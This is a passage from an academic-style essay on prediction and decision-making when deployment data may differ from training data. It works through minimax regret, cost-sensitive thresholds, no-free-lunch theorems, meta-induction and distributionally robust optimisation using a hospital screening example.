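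So the case against clearing depends partly on the option to abstain. When the only alternative is to treat everyone, assuming stationarity can be sensible even for someone who worries about shifts, provided the cost of a missed illness is not too high. If that cost is 300, the largest regret is 21 for clearing and 6.9 for treating, so treating is also the minimax regret choice.

Both rules also depend on which states the hospital lists. If it includes the state in which 60% of low scorers are ill, the largest regret from clearing rises from 6 to 56, while the largest regret from referral stays at 3. A hospital with good reason to rule that state out should leave it off the list, because otherwise a remote possibility could determine how it treats every patient.

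### The treatment threshold

The treatment threshold given earlier follows from comparing expected costs. At a probability of illness p, clearing costs pM on average and treating (1 − p)F, where F is the cost of needless treatment. Treating is therefore cheaper when

pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F/(F + M).

With the costs above, the threshold is 10/110, or about 9.1%, so treating low scorers has a lower expected cost than clearing them when 10% are ill but not when 1% are. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule for any table of costs, which is to choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost given the probability of each class. If the hospital can also refer patients, referral has the lowest expected cost when the probability of illness is between 4% and 60%. This is an instance of Chow's rule for when a classifier should abstain.

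Bayes' rule gives the same condition in terms of the prior odds, π/(1 − π), where π is the share of all patients who are ill. If the likelihood ratio is how many times as common the patient's results are among the ill as among the healthy, treating is cheaper than clearing when

likelihood ratio × π/(1 − π) × M/F > 1.

The formula multiplies the prior odds by the cost of a missed illness, so raising either by the same factor has the same effect on the decision. When the illness rate among low scorers rises from 1% to 10%, their odds of illness rise elevenfold. This affects the choice between clearing and treating as much as raising the cost of a missed illness from 100 to 1,100 would. A hospital that would reconsider its policy if missed cases became eleven times as harmful has the same reason to reconsider after the shift.

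If the two health systems with sepsis rates of 7.1% and 2.2% both use these costs, the first should treat patients whose likelihood ratio is above about 1.3, and the second should treat only those whose ratio is above about 4.4. A patient whose results are three times as common among people with sepsis as among people without it should therefore receive treatment at the first but not at the second.

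Uncertainty about costs and uncertainty about illness rates are therefore closely related. *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) calculates a classifier's total cost by multiplying the number of cases in each of the two classes by that class's error rate and cost per error, then adding the results. Doubling the number of ill patients has the same effect on the total as doubling the cost of missing one.

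### Calibration, label shift and error costs

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, apply this reasoning to the scores that medical researchers use to compare models. They point out that researchers who use ordinary accuracy treat both kinds of error as equally costly and assume that the patients a model is used on will resemble those it was tested on. Flores and colleagues relate the two assumptions by proving that cost-weighted accuracy at one illness rate equals ordinary accuracy at another.

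In the screening example, missing an illness is ten times as bad as treating someone needlessly, so the conversion multiplies the odds of illness by ten. Weighted accuracy with 1% of patients ill is the same as ordinary accuracy with about 9% ill, where clearing everyone would still be right most of the time. If the share of ill patients rises to 10%, the equivalent share is about 53%, and treating everyone would be right more often. Under unequal costs, a moderate shift can therefore affect the choice as much as a very large shift would under a count payoff.

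Costs in real medicine can be even more unequal. For syphilis, Flores and colleagues put the cost of a missed case at 10 to 100 times that of needless treatment, so the risk threshold for treatment is between 1% and 9.1%. At their illustrative ratio of 30, it is about 3.2%. A patient with a 5% risk should receive treatment under some of these ratios but not others, however accurate the model is.

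Under label shift, where only the illness rate changes, a doctor can correct for the shift and for unequal costs together. She multiplies the odds from the model's score by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old, and treats if the corrected probability exceeds F/(F + M). For a model trained where 7.1% of patients have sepsis and used where 2.2% do, this is the same as raising the cut-off on the uncorrected score from 9.1% to about 25%.

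The correction works only if the model was well calibrated where it was trained, so that, for example, about 20% of the patients with a score of 20% were ill. If the doctor knows the local illness rate, the scores need to be reliable only near the cut-off, where they affect whether she treats. If she knows only that the rate lies between 2.2% and 7.1%, the right cut-off could be anywhere from 9.1% to 25%, and the scores have to be reliable throughout that range.

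Flores and colleagues therefore propose to evaluate models over a range of illness rates. The user sets the relative cost of the two errors and gives the lowest and highest plausible rates. The score averages the net benefit of the model's decisions over that range, spreading the weight evenly over the log odds of illness. If the rate could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about half the weight goes to rates below 1 in 1,000. The AUC can't replace this score, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. For a calibrated model, the AUC reflects average accuracy over many illness rates, but the model's own scores determine the weights, so comparing the AUCs of two models may mean comparing averages over different populations.

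Flores and colleagues illustrate the difference with predictions of death in hospital from the public part of eICU, a database of intensive-care patients. The AUC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, but the predictions were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for Caucasian patients. They warn that the public sample is too small to support conclusions about the full database, so the example illustrates the method but is weak evidence about the model.

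Their score clearly improves on ordinary accuracy for a hospital that expects its illness rate to differ from the developer's. But an average over a range can look good even if the model does badly at one end of it. The method also assumes label shift. If the low scores in the screening example became less reliable because a laboratory changed its equipment, correcting for the overall illness rate would not make them reliable again.

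Methods from other fields also require information about the cases they are applied to. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) considers loans, where mistaking a likely defaulter for a reliable borrower may cost the lender much more than the opposite mistake. The classifier with the lowest expected cost uses the probabilities of default and repayment among the new applicants, which may differ from those in the training data.

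*Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, by Provost and Fawcett, shows how to combine several classifiers into a hybrid that does at least as well as the best of them under any error costs and class rates. This result comes closer to the dominance that defenders claim for the stationarity assumption. A hospital with such a hybrid would never do better by committing in advance to one of the original classifiers, but it would have to supply the error costs and the local illness rate when it used the hybrid. The dominant option here is therefore to adapt to the conditions in use, and a hospital that assumes they match the training data gives up that advantage.

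### Evaluating a procedure in every state

Dominitz and Manski want researchers to evaluate every prediction method in Wald's way, across all the states the researchers consider possible. They think it is particularly important to list the populations someone might want predictions about, because this makes researchers face the possibility that the future will differ from the past.

The statistician David Cox raised a similar concern in 2001, when he commented on Breiman's article in favour of accuracy on test data. Cox thought Breiman's approach might be better when new cases were directly similar to the training data, but that prediction under quite different conditions was more tentative without some understanding of the process behind the data. Breiman replied that he agreed. Manski, in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, complains that Breiman never explained why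 accuracy on test sets should be the criterion.

Dominitz and Manski give a method for calculating maximum regret in treatment problems. The researcher lists a grid of states, works out the procedure's expected regret in each, and takes the largest. In most problems she has to estimate the chance of a wrong choice by simulation, but in the screening example she can calculate it exactly.

Suppose the hospital looks up what happened to 40 of its own recent low scorers. It clears new low scorers if at most one of the 40 was ill, and otherwise refers them. If the true rate is 1%, the hospital will refer them by mistake about 6% of the time. Each mistake costs 3 per patient, so the expected regret is about 0.18. If the true rate is 10%, it will clear them by mistake about 8% of the time, at a cost of 6 per patient, so the expected regret is about 0.48.

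The hospital can repeat this calculation for every illness rate from 0% to 60%, above which treating would be cheaper than referral.

| Procedure | Largest expected regret, rates from 0% to 60% |
|---|---|
| Always clear | 56 |
| Always refer | 4 |
| Check 40 local records first | about 0.66 |

The regret from checking first is largest when the illness rate is about 7%, where two or more ill patients among the 40 are likely but far from certain. Checking first is never far from the best choice, but it is not dominant, because always clearing does slightly better when the true rate is 1%.

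The hospital still has to assume that its next patients will resemble the last 40. This is also a kind of stationarity assumption, but it is usually safer than assuming that the hospital's patients resemble the developer's.

The calculation is easy because only one number is unknown. In most real problems, a state includes the whole relation between the outcome and many patient characteristics, so there are infinitely many states to search. Dominitz and Manski suggest using a finite grid when losses change smoothly from one state to the next. Searching over all possible procedures is usually even harder, and they know of no generally applicable method. They discuss Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer's model of blocked coronary arteries, built from almost 250,000 emergency visits with more than 16,000 characteristics per patient. Dominitz and Manski concede that nobody can currently carry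 out their kind of evaluation on a problem that large. Their own worked examples also leave out distribution shift. They argue well for evaluating predictors under distribution shift, but they have not shown how to do so for a large model.

A reviewer of Dominitz and Manski's paper objected that machine learning had produced breakthroughs nobody could have imagined 15 years earlier, despite its lack of statistical theory. They reply that these breakthroughs came from more data, faster computers and new methods such as deep neural networks, not from testing on held-out data. This may be too dismissive, because developers used held-out tests to decide which new methods to keep. But the breakthroughs Dominitz and Manski accept are in predicting events in stable populations, so we may learn little from the reviewer's examples about what happens when populations change.

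The computational difficulty may also matter less than it seems. Manski notes that a simple procedure with small maximum regret may be useful even if it is not the best possible, and even if another procedure weakly dominates it. A hospital can compare a few procedures that it could use, across the illness rates and costs that its staff consider plausible, instead of searching every possible procedure.

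### What an error-free test record can show

Even if P and Q are exactly the same, a good test result may not justify relying on a predictor when errors are very expensive. Suppose the test cases are independent draws from the deployment distribution. If the predictor's true error rate is r, the chance that it makes no errors in n tests is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of r for which the chance of seeing no errors in n tests is 5%. For large n, the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 tests without an error, the limit is about 0.1%.

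If an error costs 10,000, an error rate of 0.1% means an expected cost of 10 per case, while a referral costs 4. The true rate may be far lower, but the test doesn't show this. The tester would need about 7,500 cases without an error to bring the limit on expected cost down to 4. More generally, if an error costs M and a referral costs R, she needs about 3M/R error-free cases, so she needs ten times as many if an error costs ten times as much.

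When a sample is small, researchers can easily mistake an unreliable system for a reliable one. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment on how AI models respond when their tools fail at random. For each of the three lowest failure rates, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the researchers ran 30 batches of at most 50 trials. None of these 90 batches contained a failure. The formula predicts that about 88 of them would have none, so this result was almost exactly what chance would produce.

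Tests of whether language models will give harmful answers have the same problem and can easily miss rare failures. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 73% chance of passing all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT, a public test. Bringing that chance below 5% would take about 3,000 prompts, and the largest of the eight public tests in the paper has 2,100. For a model that fails once in 100 prompts, 299 are enough, and seven of the eight tests have at least that many. The paper recommends reporting an upper limit on the failure rate when a test finds no harmful answers. For a test with 2,100 prompts, that limit is 0.14%, or about one in 700.

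A predictor can also be more likely than not to pass its test and then fail in use, with no shift at all. Suppose it errs on average once in 10N cases, and a developer tests it on N. The chance that it passes without an error is

(1 − 1/(10N))ᴺ ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 90%.

If people then use the predictor on 10N new cases, the chance of at least one error is about 63%. With N = 3,000, the error rate is 1 in 30,000. An error that costs 10,000 then adds only 0.33 to the average cost per case, which most users could accept. An error that costs a million adds 33. The test result is the same for either cost, so it can't show whether the predictor is good enough.

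*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) considers a developer who tests a system repeatedly on independent inputs and sorts the failures into kinds, aiming to certify the system for release based on the remaining probability of a new kind of failure. This probability is more informative than a simple error rate, since a developer can often prevent a kind of failure she already knows about. But she would still have to multiply it by the cost of such a failure before deciding on release. The method also assumes a fixed deployment distribution, so its guarantee may no longer hold if the inputs change after release.

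A hospital can make its test cases match its deployment cases by choosing them at random from the patients on whom it uses the tool. The test will then be a fair sample of those patients even if the training data came from somewhere quite different. It still estimates average performance, and an average over 3,000 patients may give no warning of an error that happens once in 30,000. (Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist, argues that judging predictors by averages already favours statistical rules.)

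### The best case for assuming stationarity

The best defence of the assumption in the screening example is weaker than a claim of dominance. Clearing the patient is admissible because every other action costs more when nothing has changed. It also has the lowest expected cost if the probability of a shift is below 1/3. A hospital that has used the same tool for years, with a stable illness rate and no change in its equipment or patients, might reasonably think the probability is much lower than that.

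Caution also has costs. If nothing has changed, referring 10,000 low scorers costs 30,000 units more than clearing them and takes up specialists' time that sicker patients may need. If a longer queue raised the cost of each referral above 10 units, clearing would cost less than referring in both states. A hospital that refused to rely on any model until it could rule out every shift would probably do its patients more harm than good.

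Admissibility is a weak recommendation, however. Referring everyone is admissible too, because it has the lowest cost after a shift. And the limit of 1/3 applies only if the hospital must choose between clearing everyone and referring everyone. Suppose it puts the probability of a shift at 10%. Clearing everyone then costs 1.9 per patient on average, while checking 40 local records first costs about 1.5. If checking the records costs almost nothing, it is better than clearing everyone when the probability of a shift is above about 3%.

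The defence can therefore still succeed, but it needs evidence that a shift is very unlikely, that errors do fairly little harm or that checking takes a lot of resources. Unlike Reichenbach's argument, it requires the hospital to estimate the odds.

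## Theorems about learning when the future may differ

Assuming stationarity loses nothing only if every other method would do just as badly when the future is unlike the past. One family of theorems seems to show that they would, because no learning method beats any other when every possible world counts equally. But other results describe methods that do well even though the distribution keeps changing, or that nearly match the best available method whatever happens.

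### The no-free-lunch theorems

David Wolpert published the first no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with someone who eats oatmeal every morning and tries to predict, from earlier mornings alone, whether it will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible sequences of good and bad bowls, and 128 possible rules for predicting them. Some rules are sensible, such as expecting more of the same, and others are perverse, but each is right every day in exactly one sequence, wrong once in three, wrong twice in three others, and wrong every day in the last. Averaged over the eight sequences, every rule is wrong half the time, because after any series of mornings, half of the sequences still possible continue with a good bowl and half with a bad one.

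In the general version, a target f gives the outcome for every possible input. A learner sees the outcomes for m inputs, and its loss C depends only on inputs it has not seen. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, states that for a broad class of loss functions the sum

Σ over f of P(C | f, m)

is the same for every learning algorithm. Suppose three yes-or-no questions describe each patient, so there are eight possible records, and the training data cover six of them. That leaves four ways to label the other two. Any classifier gets both right under one labelling, one right under two labellings, and neither right under the last.

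Wolpert (2020) concludes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that, on this average, choosing the candidate with the highest error on held-out cases ("anti-cross-validation") does as well as choosing the one with the lowest (ordinary cross-validation).

Wolpert's theorem assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same from training to testing, so it is not a result about distribution shift, though it is easy to misread as one. The methods tie because, in the average over targets, the outcome for one input is unrelated to the outcomes for all the others. To defend assuming stationarity, one would have to show that methods differ while the assumption holds and become equally bad when it fails, and Wolpert did not prove that.

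### Unequal costs break the tie

Wolpert's proof also requires what he calls a homogeneous loss function, meaning that every prediction has the same list of possible losses. Counting errors satisfies this condition because predicting "ill" and predicting "healthy" each have a loss of 0 under one outcome and 1 under the other. The costs in the screening example do not satisfy the condition.

| | Patient ill | Patient healthy | Average if both are equally likely |
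|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Treat | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Refer | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In Wolpert's average, each unseen label is equally likely, so every new patient has a 50% chance of being ill whatever the records suggest. Clearing and treating are then each wrong half the time, and a hospital that counts errors has no reason to prefer either. A hospital that counts costs has a clear ranking. If a learning method leads it to clear a share c of new patients, treat a share t and refer the rest, the expected cost per patient is

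50c + 5t + 4(1 − c − t) = 4 + 46c + t.

This cost is lowest when c and t are both zero, so the hospital should refer everyone regardless of the data. Any method that sometimes does something else costs more. If a hospital cleared all low scorers because only 1% of them were ill in its training data, its cost would be more than twelve times that of referring them all. Without a specialist, treating everyone would still cost a tenth as much as clearing everyone.

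Even when learning is impossible, some methods do better than others once errors have unequal costs, and relying on the training data can be the most costly choice. Referral wins here because its cost is low, and no method has predicted anything better. But the hospital still has to choose an action, and the stationarity assumption leads it to choose the wrong one.

### Which worlds the average counts

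Most critics of the theorems object to the uniform average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis in which R. Bharat Rao and colleagues called a world that follows this average a random universe "in which learning is impossible". In that world, even if 1,000 low scorers in a row were healthy, the next one would still have a 50% chance of being ill. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz adds that, under the uniform distribution, an endless sequence of zeros and ones has probability 1 of being one that no computer program could generate and in which half the outcomes are ones. Someone who adopts this distribution is therefore certain in advance that there is no pattern to find.

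Wolpert uses the uniform distribution to compare algorithms and denies that he recommends it. He proves that algorithms also tie when averaged over all possible probability distributions on targets, so pointing out that the real world isn't uniform doesn't show which algorithm suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the same doubt arises about this second average, and that anyone who concludes that all algorithms are equivalent must justify weighting the possibilities equally. Their reply seems right. A hospital's staff know a good deal about how illness shows up in blood tests, and they have no reason to ignore that knowledge and weight all possibilities equally.

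Baxter (1999), in *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error*, objected to another condition of Wolpert's proof, that no training input appears in the test. If the distribution of test inputs is the same for every training set, this condition can hold only when no input that could occur in training can occur in testing. Baxter compares this to training a neural network on handwritten characters and testing it on faces. He also argues that a huge number of possible inputs would not make the theorem relevant, because repeats would be very rare but still possible. Wolpert later rejected a related argument. Many guarantees in learning theory hold for each target separately and average over possible training sets. Wolpert argues that, without an assumption about which targets are likely, these guarantees imply nothing about the loss on new inputs given the one training set a person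 has.

The part of the theory that survives these criticisms counts against the claim that assuming stationarity has no downside. Sterkenburg and Grünwald drop the uniform average and keep a weaker result. Any algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. In a standard textbook version, the first algorithm's expected error is above one in four, while the other makes no errors. So if a method that assumes stationarity fails in some situation, another method may still succeed there.

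The successful rival might be a rule that nobody had reason to choose, such as one that ignores the data and happens to give the right answers. That matters for deciding which method is sensible, but even a lucky rival refutes dominance. Gordon Belot, a philosopher whose results Sterkenburg and Grünwald also discuss, goes further for computable methods of predicting endless sequences. For each such method, he finds another that succeeds wherever the first one does and in other cases too, so no computable method is best.

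Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that learning can still be justified relative to a set of candidate rules that the user thinks plausible. ERM and cross-validation need this set as an input along with the data. Learning theory can then show that, relative to the set, ERM is better than its opposite, which picks the rule that fits the data worst. The user has to justify the set with knowledge of the problem, which may include how the problem changes over time.

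### Change that follows a pattern

Suppose 1% of a hospital's low scorers are ill in summer and 10% in winter, and the seasons are equally long. If the hospital ignores the date, it sees an average rate of 5.5%. Clearing everyone would cost 5.5 per patient and referring everyone would cost 4, so it refers everyone. If it uses the date, it can clear patients in summer at a cost of 1 and refer them in winter at a cost of 4, for an average of 2.5. The hospital can still learn from past data what to do in each season, even though the distribution keeps changing.

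*Prospective Learning* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a general theory. Its learner chooses a sequence of rules, one for each future time, and tries to minimise the average loss over the whole future. In the paper's simplest example, an outcome is 1 with probability 0.2 at odd times and 0.8 at even times. A learner that always makes the same prediction is wrong half the time, however much data it has, while one that predicts 0 at odd times and 1 at even times can reach an error rate of 20%, the lowest possible.

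They prove that on some processes ERM without time as an input does no better than chance, and that on others it beats chance but never approaches the lowest achievable loss. Their alternative, prospective ERM, minimises past loss over rules that take both the time and the case as inputs. It approaches the lowest achievable loss with high probability if the process belongs to a known finite family and two conditions hold. The candidate rules must include some that come arbitrarily close to the best possible performance, and each rule's past loss must become a good guide to its future loss. The second condition also assumes that the future resembles the past, but in its pattern of change rather than in its distribution. If the seasons in the hospital example stopped, a learner that relied on them would make errors.

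De Silva and colleagues tested prospective ERM on artificial data and two standard sets of images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object). For the images, they cycled through four tasks, switching every ten steps, so that the same label meant a different kind of image in different tasks. Guessing gave an error rate of about 74%. Prospective ERM approached the lowest possible error, while three methods that didn't use time as an input did far worse: a network fitted to all past data, a network continually updated on the latest eight cases, and an algorithm designed for tasks that change without notice. They got similar results when tasks followed one another partly at random.

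These are favourable conditions for a learner that uses time. De Silva and colleagues deliberately chose regular patterns. They judged each method by the rule it had at a given moment, applied unchanged to everything afterwards, whereas a hospital could retrain its model every month. They also counted all errors equally, although their theorem allows any bounded loss. Their results depended on the network's design too. On CIFAR-10, adding the time to the image itself instead of near the network's last layer raised the error rate by almost 20 percentage points.

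In *Prospective Learning in Retrospect*, later work by members of the same group, Bai, Shuai and colleagues (2025) tested a process with a steady trend, so that every moment brought a new task. A network that received time as powers (t, t², t³ and so on) learned the trend but did badly on a repeating cycle, while one that received time as waves of various frequencies did best on the cycle but not on the trend. The learner can thus cope with endless change, but only if its designer has guessed roughly what kind of change to expect. A network that saw each case only once also needed nearly ten times as much data as one that could revisit old cases.

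Bai, Acharyya and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control*, extend the theorem to a learner whose actions affect what it sees next. They test their method with an agent that moves along a seven-cell track to find rewards that alternate between two places. It learned the task far faster than reinforcement learning algorithms, even those given the time as an input. They leave open how much data the method needs to reach a given level of performance, which a hospital would want to know before relying on it for high-stakes decisions.

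An alternative to extrapolating a pattern is to keep consulting recent cases. Gammell, Thapaliya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Query History*, train a classifier to look up relevant past examples with known outcomes, including examples that arrive after its training ends. On artificial data and Amazon reviews of electronics, it was more robust to distribution shift than standard classifiers. It needs a continuing supply of correct outcomes, but its designers don't have to specify the form of the change in advance. (For changing time series, Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, prove a guarantee for a forecaster that can pay for an expert's prediction.)

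### When matching the deployment distribution is not best

Even someone who knows the deployment distribution exactly may do better to train on a different one. Pérez-Guijarro (2025), in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, proves this for rules that assign 0 or 1 to strings of n bits. He assumes that the learner must finish in a reasonable amount of time and that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on such functions, although nobody has proved that they exist.

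His construction starts with a secret key of n bits, which determines a rule whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. He changes the rule on n special inputs so that each reveals one bit of the key. Suppose n is 100 and each deployment case is equally likely to be any of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. The chance that a training case from the same distribution is special is then about 1 in 10²⁸, so the learner will never see one and cannot do much better than guessing. If the training cases are instead drawn only from the special inputs, a thousand of them will almost certainly reveal the whole key, and the learner can then predict every output.

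Pérez-Guijarro acknowledges that the example is artificial because a few inputs are so much more informative than the rest, and he leaves open whether more natural problems have this property. The result also depends on the time limit, because a learner with unlimited computing time could work out the rule from a moderate number of ordinary cases. The successful learner uses the special inputs to infer a rule that applies elsewhere, without assuming that P = Q. The theorem therefore concerns which cases to collect, a choice like a medical school's when it teaches from selected cases instead of a random sample of patients. It refutes the idea that making P equal to Q is always best, but it doesn't show that ignoring an unplanned shift is harmful.

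### Guarantees that need no stationarity

The theory of prediction with expert advice makes no assumption about where the data come from. Suppose m methods each make a forecast in every round, the outcome then becomes known, and each method suffers a loss between 0 and 1. A forecaster who wants to do almost as well as the best of them can weight each method according to its past performance. If method i has a total loss of Lᵢ so far, its weight is

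wᵢ = exp(−ηLᵢ),

where η is a positive number that controls how quickly the forecaster turns away from methods that do badly. Her own forecast is the weighted average of theirs.

The proof of the guarantee follows the sum of the weights, W, which starts at m. Let L be the forecaster's total loss after n rounds and L* the total loss of the best method. W is at least as large as the best method's weight, so ln W ≥ −ηL*. If the loss function is convex, which means that the loss from an average forecast is never more than the average of the separate losses, one can also show that ln W ≤ ln m − ηL + nη²/8. Combining the two gives

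L − L* ≤ (ln m)/η + nη/8.

If the forecaster knows n in advance, the best choice of η makes her average regret per round at most √(ln m/(2n)). If she doesn't, she can lower η as she goes along. Schurz, who uses this result in his book *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), gives the bound as

1.78 × √(ln m/n).

The proof makes no assumption about the data distribution, so the bound holds even if an opponent chooses each outcome to maximize the forecaster's loss. With the two forecasters who take turns being right, copying the last winner always failed. The weighted forecaster ends up near the midpoint between their forecasts, and her average loss is about one half, the same as theirs.

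The bound shrinks slowly, however. With ten methods, she needs about 73,000 rounds before she can be sure that her average regret is at most 0.01. If one error can cost 100 times as much, the bound on her regret is 100 times as large, and keeping it to 0.01 takes 10,000 times as many rounds, or about 730 million. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of methods, so going from ten methods to a thousand triples it.

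In the screening example, a hospital that checked 40 of its own records could keep its expected regret to about 0.66 per patient, provided that its next patients resembled those 40. Without any such assumption, a hospital that used this method to weight clearing, treating and referring would need about 80,000 patients for the same guarantee. It can't average these actions for one patient, so it would have to choose one at random according to the weights, and the guarantee would apply to its expected cost. It would also have to find out what each action would have cost, which may be hard if treatment hides whether a patient was ill.

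The guarantee is also relative to the available methods. If illness rates follow the seasons as before, the best single action is to refer everyone, at an average cost of 4. The bound ensures that the hospital eventually does about as well as that, but changing its policy with the seasons would have reduced the average cost to 2.5. The hospital would have to include the seasonal policy among its methods to get a guarantee relative to that lower cost. If every available method is dangerous, a forecaster may do great harm even with zero regret.

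### Meta-induction and its critics

Schurz thinks these results provide what Reichenbach was looking for. His strategy, meta-induction, weights methods by their past success. Its guarantee holds in every possible sequence of events, so he considers the strategy justified without the assumption that nature is uniform. He then adds the empirical premise that scientific induction has so far been more successful than its rivals, and concludes that a meta-inductivist should now give it most of the weight.

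The philosopher Eckhart Arnold objected that the guarantee covers only a finite number of methods, although there are infinitely many ways to predict. This is a problem because the bound grows without limit as m does. Schurz replied that finite beings can consult only finitely many methods. Tom Sterkenburg argued that people keep inventing new methods, so the guarantee must cover a growing list. Schurz then extended his theorem to growing lists, provided that the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially with time. In that case ln m grows more slowly than n, and the average regret still shrinks to zero. This seems to answer the theoretical objection. But a newly invented method has no record yet, and a forecaster may suffer large losses over many rounds before she gives it enough weight.

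Sterkenburg's other reservations are about the empirical step. Schurz's argument requires that some recognisable scientific method has done clearly better than the alternatives, and even then it only justifies staying with that method for now. This may disappoint a philosopher who wants a lasting justification of induction, but it is enough for a hospital, which can review its choice of model as new outcomes come in. It doesn't give the hospital a reason to assume stationarity in advance.

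In his paper on meta-induction, Wolpert objects that his theorems apply to Schurz's strategies too. If every sequence of outcomes is equally likely and only errors count, meta-induction is wrong half the time, like every other method. He accepts the regret bounds but says that they compare methods within each sequence, while his theorems compare each method's average across all sequences. He argues that, on the usual Bayesian view, an advantage in within-sequence comparisons is no reason to prefer a method. He adds that working scientists consider only a few theories and rarely switch between them, so the bounds have little bearing on actual science.

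Schurz answers that the uniform distribution is heavily biased against induction, and that his guarantee does not depend on any distribution. Wolpert objects that Schurz wrongly takes him to favour the uniform distribution. He also criticises Schurz's preferred alternative, which treats all frequencies of ones as equally likely, arguing that statistical physics works well with a uniform distribution over sequences.

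The two results are compatible. In a patternless world, a meta-inductivist who counts errors loses nothing on average, because no other method can do better there. In a world with a pattern that one of her methods can exploit, she eventually does almost as well as that method. This comes closer than anything in Reichenbach to showing that a strategy has little to lose, but it isn't dominance, because the best method does slightly better than she does in the world whose pattern it exploits. The strategy with this guarantee treats a model fitted under stationarity as one method among several and reduces its weight if it starts to fail, so the strategy itself does not assume stationarity.

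### When no single error matters much

Guarantees that take hold slowly can be good enough when each mistake does little harm and feedback is frequent. In *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. People then care only about average performance over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Christiano argues that continual retraining is enough to handle distribution shift in this setting. The system may do badly for a while after each change, but it soon learns from the new cases, and the temporary losses hardly affect the average.

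Whether a hospital is in this position depends on its costs and on how quickly it notices a change. Suppose it clears all 50 low scorers it sees each day and takes 30 days to discover that their illness rate has risen from 1% to 10%. If a missed illness costs 100, clearing costs 6 more per patient than referral during those 30 days, or 9,000 in total. Referring everyone as a precaution costs 3 more per patient than clearing them while the rate is still 1%, or 150 a day. The precaution is therefore cheaper only if the shift comes within 60 days. If shifts are rarer than that, the hospital does better to rely on the model and keep it up to date.

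If a missed illness costs 300, the same 30-day delay costs 39,000, while the precaution costs only 50 a day. Referring everyone is then cheaper if the shift comes within the next 780 days, or just over two years. The hospital could also shorten the delay by checking outcomes more often. Finding the shift after three days instead of 30 would cut the loss to 3,900, and the precaution would then be worthwhile only if the shift came within 78 days.

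Faster retraining does not help when a single error can outweigh everything the hospital saves or prevent anyone from correcting the system afterwards, because the outcome needed to train the model to avoid that error arrives only after the harm is done.

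## Training for the worst case within a set of shifts

When the errors that follow a shift are too harmful to learn from, a hospital can try to prepare its model beforehand. ERM minimises the average loss on the training cases:

min over f of (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Under distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the developer first chooses a set U of distributions that might occur in deployment. She then picks the rule whose largest expected loss over that set is smallest:

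min over f of max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Here E_Q is the average over cases drawn from Q. If U contains only the training sample, the two objectives are the same. Otherwise, DRO is Wald's minimax rule with U as the list of states. The developer doesn't have to say how likely each distribution is, but she has to decide which ones to include in U.

### Two models and two groups

Suppose a hospital can choose between two models. Model A has an average loss of 1 per patient in the majority group and 10 in the minority group. Model B's average losses are 2 and 3. If the minority group makes up a share g of patients, A's overall average loss is 1 + 9g and B's is 2 + g.

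| Minority share | Average loss of A | Average loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.45 | 2.05 |
| 12.5% | 2.125 | 2.125 |
| 30% | 3.70 | 2.30 |
| 100% | 10 | 3 |

If 5% of the training cases come from the minority, ERM picks A. But B is better if the minority makes up more than 12.5% of the patients in deployment.

Whether DRO picks A or B depends on how large the hospital thinks the minority share could be. If the upper limit is 10%, the worst case for both models is a 10% share, where A's average loss is 1.9 and B's is 2.1, so DRO picks A as well. If the limit is 20%, A's worst average is 2.8 and B's is 2.2, so DRO picks B. A hospital that wants protection against every possible mix compares only the losses in the worst group, which are 10 for A and 3 for B, and therefore also picks B.

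Savage's minimax regret switches from A to B only when larger shifts are possible than DRO requires. B's largest regret is 1, which occurs when there is no minority. If the minority share can be at most u, A's largest regret is 8u − 1, so A remains the choice until u exceeds 25%. A hospital that expects a minority share of at most 20% would therefore choose B under DRO and A under minimax regret. DRO does not account for how much worse B performs than A when the mix of patients stays the same.

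### Which distributions to include

In the simplest sets, the proportions of known groups vary while the distribution within each group stays fixed. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) uses such a set, containing all mixes of classes or groups within a distance δ of a target mix. As δ grows, the objective moves from average accuracy at the target mix to accuracy in the worst group.

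Developers who don't want to name groups can let the weight of every single case vary. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives the usual measure of how far such a reweighting goes, the φ-divergence:

D(Q, P) = E_P[φ(q/p)]

Here q/p is the ratio of a case's probability under Q to its probability under P, and φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. Choosing φ(t) = t log t gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and φ(t) = (t − 1)² gives the χ² divergence. The set U contains every Q whose divergence from P is at most some radius r.

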